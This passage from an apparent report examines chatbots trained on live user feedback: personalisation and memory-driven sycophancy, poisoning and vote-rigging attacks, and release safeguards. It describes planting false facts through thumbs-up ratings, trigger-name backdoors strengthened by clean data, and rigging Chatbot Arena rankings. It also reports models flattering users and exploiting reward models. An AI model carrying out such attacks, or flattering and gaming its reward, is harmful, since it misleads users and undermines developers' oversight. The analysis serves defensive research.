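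Keeping the original data doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same paper, models that generated images of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a poorer final model than using real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as safe if its error stops growing, even at a higher level than necessary.

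Keeping old data can also preserve old mistakes. Hardt calculates how quickly a language model loses its initial errors when each round's new data includes some fresh human text. If 10% of the new data is fresh human text and the latest model generates the rest, about 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. If the developer also keeps everything from earlier rounds, and the original dataset was as large as each round's additions, about 77% remains. These figures assume unlimited data, so they leave out the sampling errors that cause collapse. A developer therefore has to keep enough human text to prevent collapse and collect enough new human text to correct errors in the old text.

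This seems the easiest of the three loops to manage, because a developer can save human text written before the chatbot existed but can't keep its users from changing once they use it.

### How chatbots adapt to one person

A chatbot can also adapt to each user separately, and developers have several ways of doing this.

The simplest is stored memories. During or after a conversation, a language model writes short notes such as "the user is vegetarian". *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep such notes, and that chatbots usually insert them into the hidden instructions at the start of later conversations. Other systems search the notes and add only those that seem relevant. A user profile condenses a long history into a summary of someone's traits and preferences.

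A personal reward model predicts how one user would judge an answer, often by adding a personal adjustment to a general score. For example, a long answer might have a general score of 0.7 and a short one 0.6. For a user who prefers short answers, an adjustment of −0.2 for length would lower the long answer's score to 0.5, so the short one would rank higher.

Developers can also train separate weights for each user. They usually train a small extra set, called an adapter, and leave the main model unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from written replies could do this. Nobody can easily see what an adapter has learned, whereas a user can read and delete a stored note.

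Adapting a model to one person speeds up the loop, since a note saved from one conversation can influence the next. It also removes the protection that comes from training one model on everybody's feedback, where one person's strange belief has little effect. The model's memory of that person may contain nothing to contradict the belief.

### Whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models the students' conversations, or memory profiles made from them, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing.

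| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

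For three of the models, a short profile did much more harm than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. Random conversations unrelated to the user also made Gemini and Llama more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from the length of the context.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) points to another reason why notes are worse than full conversations. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then later asked the model a related question that it could answer correctly on its own. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. When it had notes from one of three commercial memory systems instead, the rates were 18.1%, 34.3%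 and 41.2%. On science and medicine questions, the rate never exceeded 3.7%.

The notes tended to record what the user had said and leave out the chatbot's correction. With one system, Mem0, later answers were almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake or criticised it. But if the user admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memory also made the models follow the user when the user had been right, and these accurate notes corrected 72–87% of the models' own errors on moral questions.

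Agents that write their own notes can give a user's opinion more authority than it deserves. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two such systems. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never correct and described a method for keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preference. When the user asked in a new conversation for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent wrote that the client should catalogue every item.

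Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it hadn't. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of saving, because the agents chose what to save and may have been more likely to save claims they already accepted. But in a follow-up test with one model, a strong instruction not to save claims lowered the failure rate to that of runs without a saved note. Editing the note afterwards helped less, cutting failures from about 37% to 31%, but it worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

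Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 had failure rates of 71% and 53% in the two systems, while GPT-6-Sol had rates of 15% and 13%. But even in the newer models, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate.

In PersistBench, the median failure rate across 18 models was 97% on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this rate is closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

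Personal information doesn't always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users. A language model then compared the personalised answers with ordinary ones. In the percentages that follow, 50% would mean no difference. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answers were more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. In debates, they were more open to the user's opinion in 70%.

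The descriptions covered traits such as age, work and personality, but not the user's opinion on the question. That may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A personality description can help a model identify what is going wrong in someone's life, while their opinion mainly gives it something to agree with.

None of these studies trained a model on users' reactions, so they measure only how a model uses the information it has stored about a user. Rewarding the answers each user approves of would probably strengthen the effect, and OpenAI found that memory added to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update in some cases.

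### The case for personalisation and its risks

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences produces a model for an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a single model will learn to be direct, and the minority will get the wrong style every time. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60/40 on three unrelated questions of style, only 0.6³, or about 22%, are in the majority on all three.

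Gârbacea adds that the people whose preferences developers collect are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so pooling those preferences imposes their norms on everyone else. Personalised models also scored 15–30% higher than ordinary ones on LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language tasks. These are strong reasons to personalise traits such as length, formality and technical level, where users know what suits them and a mistake does little harm.

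The case for personalisation is weaker for facts and moral judgements. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their values and enable psychological manipulation, and proposes limits that apply to every user. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their formula suggests that a small one is harder to start. With a single user, it forms only if the two trust values multiply to more than 1, so either the user or the chatbot has to trust the other more than itself. However, the people most at risk may well be those who trust a chatbot more than themselves.

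A personalised chatbot also has the information it would need for targeted persuasion, including the kind seen in the experiments on vulnerable users. The resulting harm could again fail to show up in average scores.

### Telling a learned preference from a created one

Rising approval alone doesn't show whether a chatbot has learned its users' preferences or changed them to favor its behavior. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect when a model's predictions have caused changes in a data stream. An experiment would give more convincing evidence.

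To estimate b, a developer could randomly assign new users to two versions of a chatbot, one more agreeable than the other, and leave both unchanged for several months. It could then show everyone the same pairs of answers, without saying which version wrote them, and ask which they prefer. In the example at the start of this section, versions with an agreeableness of 0.2 and 0.6 would produce tastes of 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing the difference in taste (0.2) by the difference in agreeableness (0.4) gives a b of 0.5. This method is more reliable than comparing successive retrainings because outside events would affect both groups equally.

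The developer should also survey people who stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise the agreeable version could seem to have changed its users when it had only driven away those who disliked it. Comparing each person's answers before and after the trial would help show which had happened, and reporting the full distribution of changes would reveal large shifts in a small group. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such trials, but suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

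To test the effect of memory, a developer can ask the chatbot the same question with a stored note, without it, and with a note that says the opposite. The answer should follow the note when the question is how long an explanation should be, but stay the same when the question is whether a medicine is safe for everyone.

These tests can show whether a chatbot created a preference, but not whether the preference is bad. A programmer may learn from a coding assistant to like well-tested code, much as a student learns from a teacher to like difficult books. Developers could tell users how their tastes seem to have changed and ask whether they want the chatbot to keep adapting to the new tastes. Some would probably say yes, and it would be hard to argue that all of them were wrong.

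## Attacks on systems that learn from the public

Users who are honest about what they like can still teach a chatbot to flatter or mislead people. Other users try to make it worse on purpose, and almost anyone can open an account and leave feedback. In a poisoning attack, someone gets hostile examples into the training data so that the model itself changes. Brigading means coordinating votes, from many people or from one person with many accounts, to push a rating or ranking up or down. Developers can also game a public vote by tuning or choosing models to win it.

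### Tay and Lee Luda

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reports that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

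It isn't clear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often describe it as a chatbot they taught to be racist. Users could ask Tay to repeat a phrase, and some of its offensive tweets only did that. PCWorld reports that many people believed Tay also learned these phrases and used them later, but Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Tay is therefore weak evidence of how easily feedback changes a model, though it does show how quickly strangers can get a public chatbot to post offensive messages.

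In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew it about three weeks later, after it had made hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and other groups, and some users had sent it sexual abuse. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from old private chats between other people, which later led to a privacy ruling. Users probably provoked the remarks rather than taught them, so filtering their feedback wouldn't have solved the problem.

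### Helpers and trolls on BlenderBot 3

Meta expected hostile users when it put its research chatbot online in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* reports that a user who pressed thumbs-down chose a reason from a menu, such as "Nonsensical / Incorrect" or "Rude / Inappropriate". The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta saved the feedback for training later versions, which gave researchers time to look for trolls first.

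Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to find trolls. They trained a small model to recognise unsafe messages from about 200 examples. Each simulated user labelled about ten. When all users were honest, the model was wrong 4% of the time. When half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it was wrong 31% of the time.

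The best filter first splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. If a user's labels disagree with these predictions too often, the filter removes everything from that user. From the remaining users, it removes only the labels that disagree. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for a filter that checked each label without considering who gave it. Trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly, so a user's record helps to identify them.

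However, only 54% of the messages that the best filter removed were troll messages, so it also discarded a lot of useful data. The filter also raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The training data contained no messages of this kind with correct labels, so the model had no basis for spotting the false labels.

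Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then used real conversations to build an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, using a fairly arbitrary limit of 5% flagged messages per conversation. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 81% of the messages that users had liked to be good, compared with 77% of unrated messages. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. People who insult a chatbot may still rate it sincerely, so ignoring all of them would lose some useful feedback.

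Xu and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different ratings:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings, without users who often disagreed with the model | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' and filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

The crowdworkers' ratings did better even though there were only about a quarter as many. The test measured agreement with crowdworkers, which gave those ratings an advantage, but removing suspicious users clearly helped only a little. BlenderBot 3x gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. But its training also used crowdworkers' ratings and existing safety datasets, so little of the improvement can be credited to the troll filter.

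### Planting false facts with ratings

Ordinary users can attack a chatbot that learns from ratings by getting it to say something false and then pressing thumbs-up. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated this with Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time when a multiple-choice question offered it. After training, it chose the claim 51–65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had prompted the model. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking only that score would have missed the attack.

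The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. One determined person could leave 100 hostile ratings. When that many were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, with the model leaving out a security check in 60% of its solutions after only 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to replace what it knows.

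The training method also affected the results. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, but with Direct Preference Optimization the paper reports effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. It calls the results comparable, which seems to overstate their similarity.

The honest ratings in the experiments also came from a general dataset, so few of them would have contradicted the false claims. In a real product, many people ask about the stock market and would presumably object to a false report of a crash. An obscure company or a small town would be an easier target. The study is good evidence of a weakness in the method, but Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers use, so it doesn't show that a few hundred votes could corrupt ChatGPT.

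### When clean data makes poisoning worse

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. They found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so even millions of honest conversations may not cancel the effect of a few hostile ones.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. When they trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these examples, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

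Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If every example combines number lists with the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden trait, and training mostly links the trait to the number lists. Clean number lists without Michael rule that out, leaving the name. Their simplified formula for how much of the trait the model learns is

1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. But with only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data,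 the result is 6%.

Across the experiments, an attacker needed a minimum amount of poisoned data, about 500 examples for one model. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

These were small models trained to imitate examples rather than to earn users' votes, so nobody knows whether the effect would occur with ratings. The results still make a large volume of data a less reassuring defence, since a chatbot's log is full of honest conversations that closely resemble any hostile ones. They also mean a developer can't show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong.

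Earlier research is mixed on whether adding clean data weakens a poisoning attack. Clarke and colleagues cite one study in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. In another study they cite, hostile preference data failed to create a universal backdoor when it made up less than about 5% of the total. The second study is more encouraging and closer to training on users' votes.

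### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Brigading is easier to study on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models and the site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank models from those votes. An attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, mostly from their wording.

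In that study's simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, but the attacker would have had to start about 45,000 conversations because that model rarely appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. Because the ranking formula links all the scores, a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's preferred model. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and about 27,000 moved one model up 15 places.

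Rankings can be fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4 and were nearly tied, so the change would have mattered little to anyone choosing a chatbot.

As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators didn't know of any real attempts to rig its rankings. But a developer that releases whichever version wins a public vote would be exposed to the same attacks.

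### How developers game public votes

A developer can also gain an advantage without fake votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Some of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. More votes after release would shrink this error, but the company would still benefit from having chosen the version that best suits these voters.

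LMArena, the company that runs the site, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the paper's estimate of a 100-point gain has nothing to do with the real site. The estimate does come from a simulation, and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises. LMArena also says it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer, replies that this doesn't answer the complaint about hiding the other scores.

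Companies can also train on the votes and prompts they collect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site later said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference. Because that version was optimised directly for the contest, its ranking would have been a poor guide to the model that Meta released to the public, even if every voter had been honest.

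### Defences and their cost to honest minorities

Rate limits are the simplest defence, and they work best against attacks that need many attempts. With a limit of 50 votes a day, 10,000 attempts would take one account 200 days, but 200 accounts could finish in a day. Limits on each internet address make extra accounts less useful, but they also restrict people who share a connection, such as students in a hall of residence. Logins and puzzles meant to block bots make attacks harder still. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) warns that automated tools can get past such puzzles, and estimates that recognising the model behind an image costs about $5.40.

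Account reputation gives more weight to people with a long record of plausible feedback. Min and colleagues tested a detector of unusual voting patterns and found that attackers could mostly evade it by voting normally about a fifth of the time, which reduced their gain by less than 15%. Newcomers can't gain influence as easily, and neither can people who avoid logging in for privacy. If a good reputation depends on agreeing with the majority, people with unusual but sincere views may never earn one.

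A per-user cap limits how much of the training data can come from one account. If an attack needs 100 ratings and the cap is five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. This seems a sensible default because most people leave few ratings anyway, but it disadvantages small groups with a few very active members. If a dozen people report most of a chatbot's errors in Welsh, for example, a cap could discard many of their corrections.

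Robust aggregation means combining ratings in a way that a few extreme ones can't change much. Suppose 80 honest users rate an answer 3 out of 10 and 20 attackers rate it 10. The average is 4.4, but the median is still 3. The median can also hide a real problem that affects a minority of users. If 80 people rate an answer 8 and 20 blind users rate it 1 because their screen readers can't read the table in it, the median is still 8.

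Filters that remove surprising votes have a similar flaw. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model when its opponent would usually win. At the strictest setting, their attack still raised the chosen model by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. If one model should win 75% of the time and the limit is 70%, the filter removes every vote for the other model, which is a quarter of the honest votes between the two. Those votes may well come from people whose language or profession the weaker model serves better.

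Provenance records make the damage from an attack easier to repair, though they don't prevent the attack. If a developer records which account, conversation and model version produced each training example, it can remove a hostile group's data and retrain from an earlier version. The records also make feedback easier to trace to a person, which may discourage people from reporting bad answers about their sexuality, immigration status or illnesses.

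Waiting before training gives a developer time to notice a sudden burst of similar ratings. But the developer would lose some of the benefits of fast updates like Cursor's five-hour cycle, and errors that affect only a few people would last longer. A burst can also come from sincere users. Thousands of people complained about the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and a filter for coordinated attacks might have discarded their complaints.

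Most of these defences judge feedback by how it differs from everyone else's, so they can mistake a minority's legitimate feedback for an attack. A developer could instead have annotators who know the subject or speak the language check the claims in unusual clusters of feedback before training on them. This is slower and more expensive than an automatic filter, but an annotator who reads Welsh, for example, can tell a real correction in Welsh from a hoax.

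## Release tests and safeguards for models trained on live data

Training on user signals can make a chatbot worse even after the developer has removed every hostile rating. Developers therefore limit how far training can change a model, and test each version before releasing it to most users.

### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. Before the test, the developer chooses a significance level and a power. A 5% significance level means that a test of two equally good versions will show a false difference 5% of the time. If the power is 80%, the test will detect a real difference of a given size 80% of the time.

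Suppose a new version would double the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.14%. To detect the change, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where p₁ is 0.0007, p₂ is 0.0014, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. The answer is about 34,000. In groups of that size, about 24 people would show signs with the old version and 48 with the new one.

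ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI made that estimate, so the whole test would need fewer than one in 10,000 of them. With a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users, each group would need about 360,000 people, which is still possible. If such a harm goes undetected in a product this large, it is most likely because nobody measured it.

Watching a general average instead is a very inefficient way to find the harm. If each additional person harmed rates the chatbot three stars lower than they otherwise would, the average falls by 0.0007 × 3 = 0.0021 stars. Detecting that drop would take about 3.6 million users per group if ratings have a standard deviation of one star. The average goes up if the people harmed enjoy the experience.

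Less serious problems also get past A/B tests. When GitHub tested an April update to Copilot's next edit suggestions, programmers accepted suggestions 10% more often and hid them 17.5% less often. The feature also showed suggestions 17.9% more often, and GitHub's next update, in May, had to address complaints that there were too many. Other programmers wanted suggestions to appear more readily, and no single average could have shown that users were split.

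### Short tests and many candidates

People may use a new version more at first just because it is new. Suppose an update has a lasting effect of 2% on usage and a novelty effect of 6% that halves every week. Usage is up 8% in the first week but less than 3% by the fourth. Nie and colleagues typically tested each version of Meta's character chatbots on 10% of traffic for one week, which is long enough to find a broken model but too short to learn whether people become dependent on the chatbot.

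Testing many candidates creates a different problem. If a developer tests 30 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current model, each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975³⁰ ≈ 53%

GitHub rejected nearly thirty candidate models over one summer before a November version passed its A/B test. Users accepted that version's suggestions at a 26.5% higher rate, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. But testing many candidates gives a developer more chances to find one that raises the chosen measure in an unwanted way, and a stricter significance threshold doesn't prevent this.

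The same arithmetic applies to tests for harm. A developer that checks 20 harms at 5% significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 fixes this but raises the number of users needed in the psychosis example from 34,000 to about 64,000 per group. Missing a real harm is the more serious error, and at 80% power the test misses one doubling in five. At the original threshold, about 79,000 users per group would cut that to one in a hundred, and a large company has enough users to make both changes.

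### Constraints during training

The usual constraint on reinforcement learning is the penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the starting model. The standard measure of drift is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For one prompt it is

D = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y, π(y) is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference. D is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model comes to favour answers the reference rarely gives. The penalty is β times the average of D over all prompts.

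In the earlier illustration of the GPT-4o update, flattery rose from 10% of answers to about 45%. If flattery and honesty are the only two possible answers, then

D = 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) ≈ 0.41

With β = 0.02, the penalty for drifting is about 0.008. Flattery scored 0.04 higher than honesty, so an increase of 35 percentage points in flattery raised the average score by 0.014, more than the penalty. A larger β would have discouraged this drift, but it would also have discouraged useful changes, because the formula penalizes all drift alike.

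The penalty also does little to protect small groups. Raising flattery from 10% to 90% for 2% of users adds only 0.035 to the average D, about as much as raising it from 10% to 19% for everyone. A developer couldn't tell these two changes apart from the average D alone.

The reference model can be flawed, and it can also change. Nie and colleagues use a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints (versions saved during training). Many small changes can then add up to a large one. Suppose training can triple the odds of flattery in each release, and each release becomes the reference for the next. Flattery could then rise from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75% over three releases. Meta's recipe includes the penalty, but the team changed its training method along the way, so the failure of version 12 isn't a clean test of the penalty.

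A cap on the weight of user signals limits how much reward a model can gain by pleasing people. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts supports this, since the lower weight reduced helpfulness less. But a cap fails when the other rewards don't favor either answer. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer and a flattering one equally, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. Even with a thumbs weight of 0.05, the flattering answer's total reward is 0.015 higher, which at β = 0.02 raises its probability from 10% to 19%. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use these signals in reinforcement learning at all.

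Developers can also add a separate reward for the behaviour they want to protect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. Sycophancy then fell substantially, as described below. However, the model learns to avoid whatever the grader scores as sycophancy, which may not include all of it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, argues that this kind of training could eventually make sycophancy subtler and therefore more dangerous, but accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now. The worry is reasonable, particularly if a developer uses the same grader for training and testing.

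Data filters are applied before training. Meta's team removes near-duplicate prompts, caps each character at 3% of the conversations, and takes at least 10% of the samples from the first turn of a conversation. These rules stop a few popular characters from dominating training. Filters aimed at harmful behaviour are less reliable, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, some led to subtler manipulation.

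Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, before the model starts to exploit its reward. The developer needs a second measure to tell when this starts. Nie and colleagues train on scores from one preference model, but choose between checkpoints using both that model and another that compares two answers side by side. A chatbot that has learned to exploit the first preference model may not be able to exploit the second. Both were trained on data from the same annotators, though, so they could share a bias toward flattery. The team's limit on win rates is another form of early stopping and has the same weakness.

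### Safeguards at release

A behaviour test protects users only if a bad result can stop the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult prompts, the share of acceptable answers fell from 86% to 81% for sexual content and from 87% to 70% for gore. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, with a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content and extra protections for users it believed were under 18. That may have been sensible, but it shows that the decision was left to OpenAI's judgement and that bad results on these tests did not automatically block the launch.

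A test can also be too small to detect a problem. OpenAI reports that the same model's lower score on emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant, but the drop may still be real. The previous model had passed 99.2% of the time. Detecting a doubling of its failures, from 0.8% to 1.6%, would take about 2,900 independent answers from each model, and answers within one conversation aren't independent.

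Expert judgement can catch problems that no test covers, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team showed in April 2025. At GitHub, engineers use each candidate model in their daily work before it reaches customers. But a company can overrule its experts. Professional testers also differ from the people most at risk, and are unlikely to confide in a chatbot at night for three weeks.

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and pauses before expanding. If OpenAI had paused the April 2025 rollout at 5% over the weekend, a twentieth as many people would have received the update, but there would also have been fewer of the complaints that helped expose the problem. To find problems during a pause, someone has to examine the conversations of the first 5%.

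A long-running holdout group keeps the old version for months while everyone else receives each update. Comparing the two groups can reveal harms that grow too slowly for any single test to detect. Suppose each of ten releases raises the 0.07% rate by 5%. Detecting one such rise would take about 9 million users per group, but after ten releases the rate is 63% higher, and about 74,000 users per group would be enough. People in the holdout group miss real improvements, and some may leave, which makes the groups harder to compare. OpenAI doesn't mention holdout groups in its account of its 2025 release process, and neither do Cursor and GitHub in their accounts of theirs.

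Fast rollback limits the damage when other safeguards have failed. Restoring the previous GPT-4o took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the system prompt is quicker, but OpenAI acknowledges that it affects behaviour less than retraining does. Rollback also requires a good earlier version, which OpenAI arguably didn't have, and it can't undo what users have already done, such as sending a message to a relative.

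### What a five-hour cycle leaves time to test

Cursor has to fit testing and several other steps into a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues explain that the tests include CursorBench, the company's own set of coding problems, and that Cursor deploys the new version if it finds no significant regressions. Automatic tests can check thousands of answers within a cycle, including answers about mental health if the developer has written such tests. But the cycle is too short for experts to use a version for several days, or for a one-week A/B test. A week contains almost 34 cycles, so the tested version would be long out of date by the end.

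Rare harms are also harder to detect in a short window. If the 0.07% of weekly users in the earlier example were spread evenly over the week, only about 0.002% would show signs in any five-hour window. Detecting a doubling would then take about 1.1 million users per group instead of 34,000. Harms that build up over a month wouldn't appear at all.

A developer could keep updating its model quickly but compare the current version every week with the last one that passed a full review, limit the total drift from that reviewed version, and return to it if the comparison goes badly. Because the reference would stay fixed between full reviews, small changes could no longer add up unnoticed. The developer would have to discard the feedback collected from any version it withdrew, or the next model might learn the same behavior again.

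Frequent updates are probably safe enough for code suggestions with these limits, because programmers notice most failures quickly. Cursor also caught Composer's needless questions by watching how often it edited code. But I don't think existing tests justify updating a chatbot every few hours to please users if people consult it about their marriage or medication, because the most worrying harms take longer to appear than the tests last.

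### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It said it would add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations with each update.

OpenAI kept the first promise three months later, with GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, while GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The live result matters more, because the old A/B tests had measured only whether people liked the model. But OpenAI reported only the relative falls, not the actual rates.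 If 8% of answers had been sycophantic, a 75% fall would leave 2%, which would still be a lot.

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also made its existing tests of emotional reliance and mental health part of the standard review before release. Later versions of the tests simulate long conversations with difficult users and check every reply. According to OpenAI, the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

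These tests don't fully replace a sycophancy score. A chatbot may praise a terrible business plan without making its user emotionally dependent. The safety tests reported for GPT-5.5 Instant include no separate result for sycophancy. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, also objects that OpenAI's mental health measures only track whether a reply broke the company's policies, though a reply can follow those policies and still be bad for the person reading it.

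OpenAI also began to check its live experiments for harm. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it looked for an increase in bad responses about self-harm, and before releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, it also checked responses about mental health and emotional reliance. It found no increase either time, but both times it said it would investigate disparities between its offline tests and its live results.

By September 2026, OpenAI had extended blocking tests to internal use, requiring new models of GPT-6 Astra's class to pass alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company introduced this requirement after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra repeat more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour as with its predecessor.

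### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

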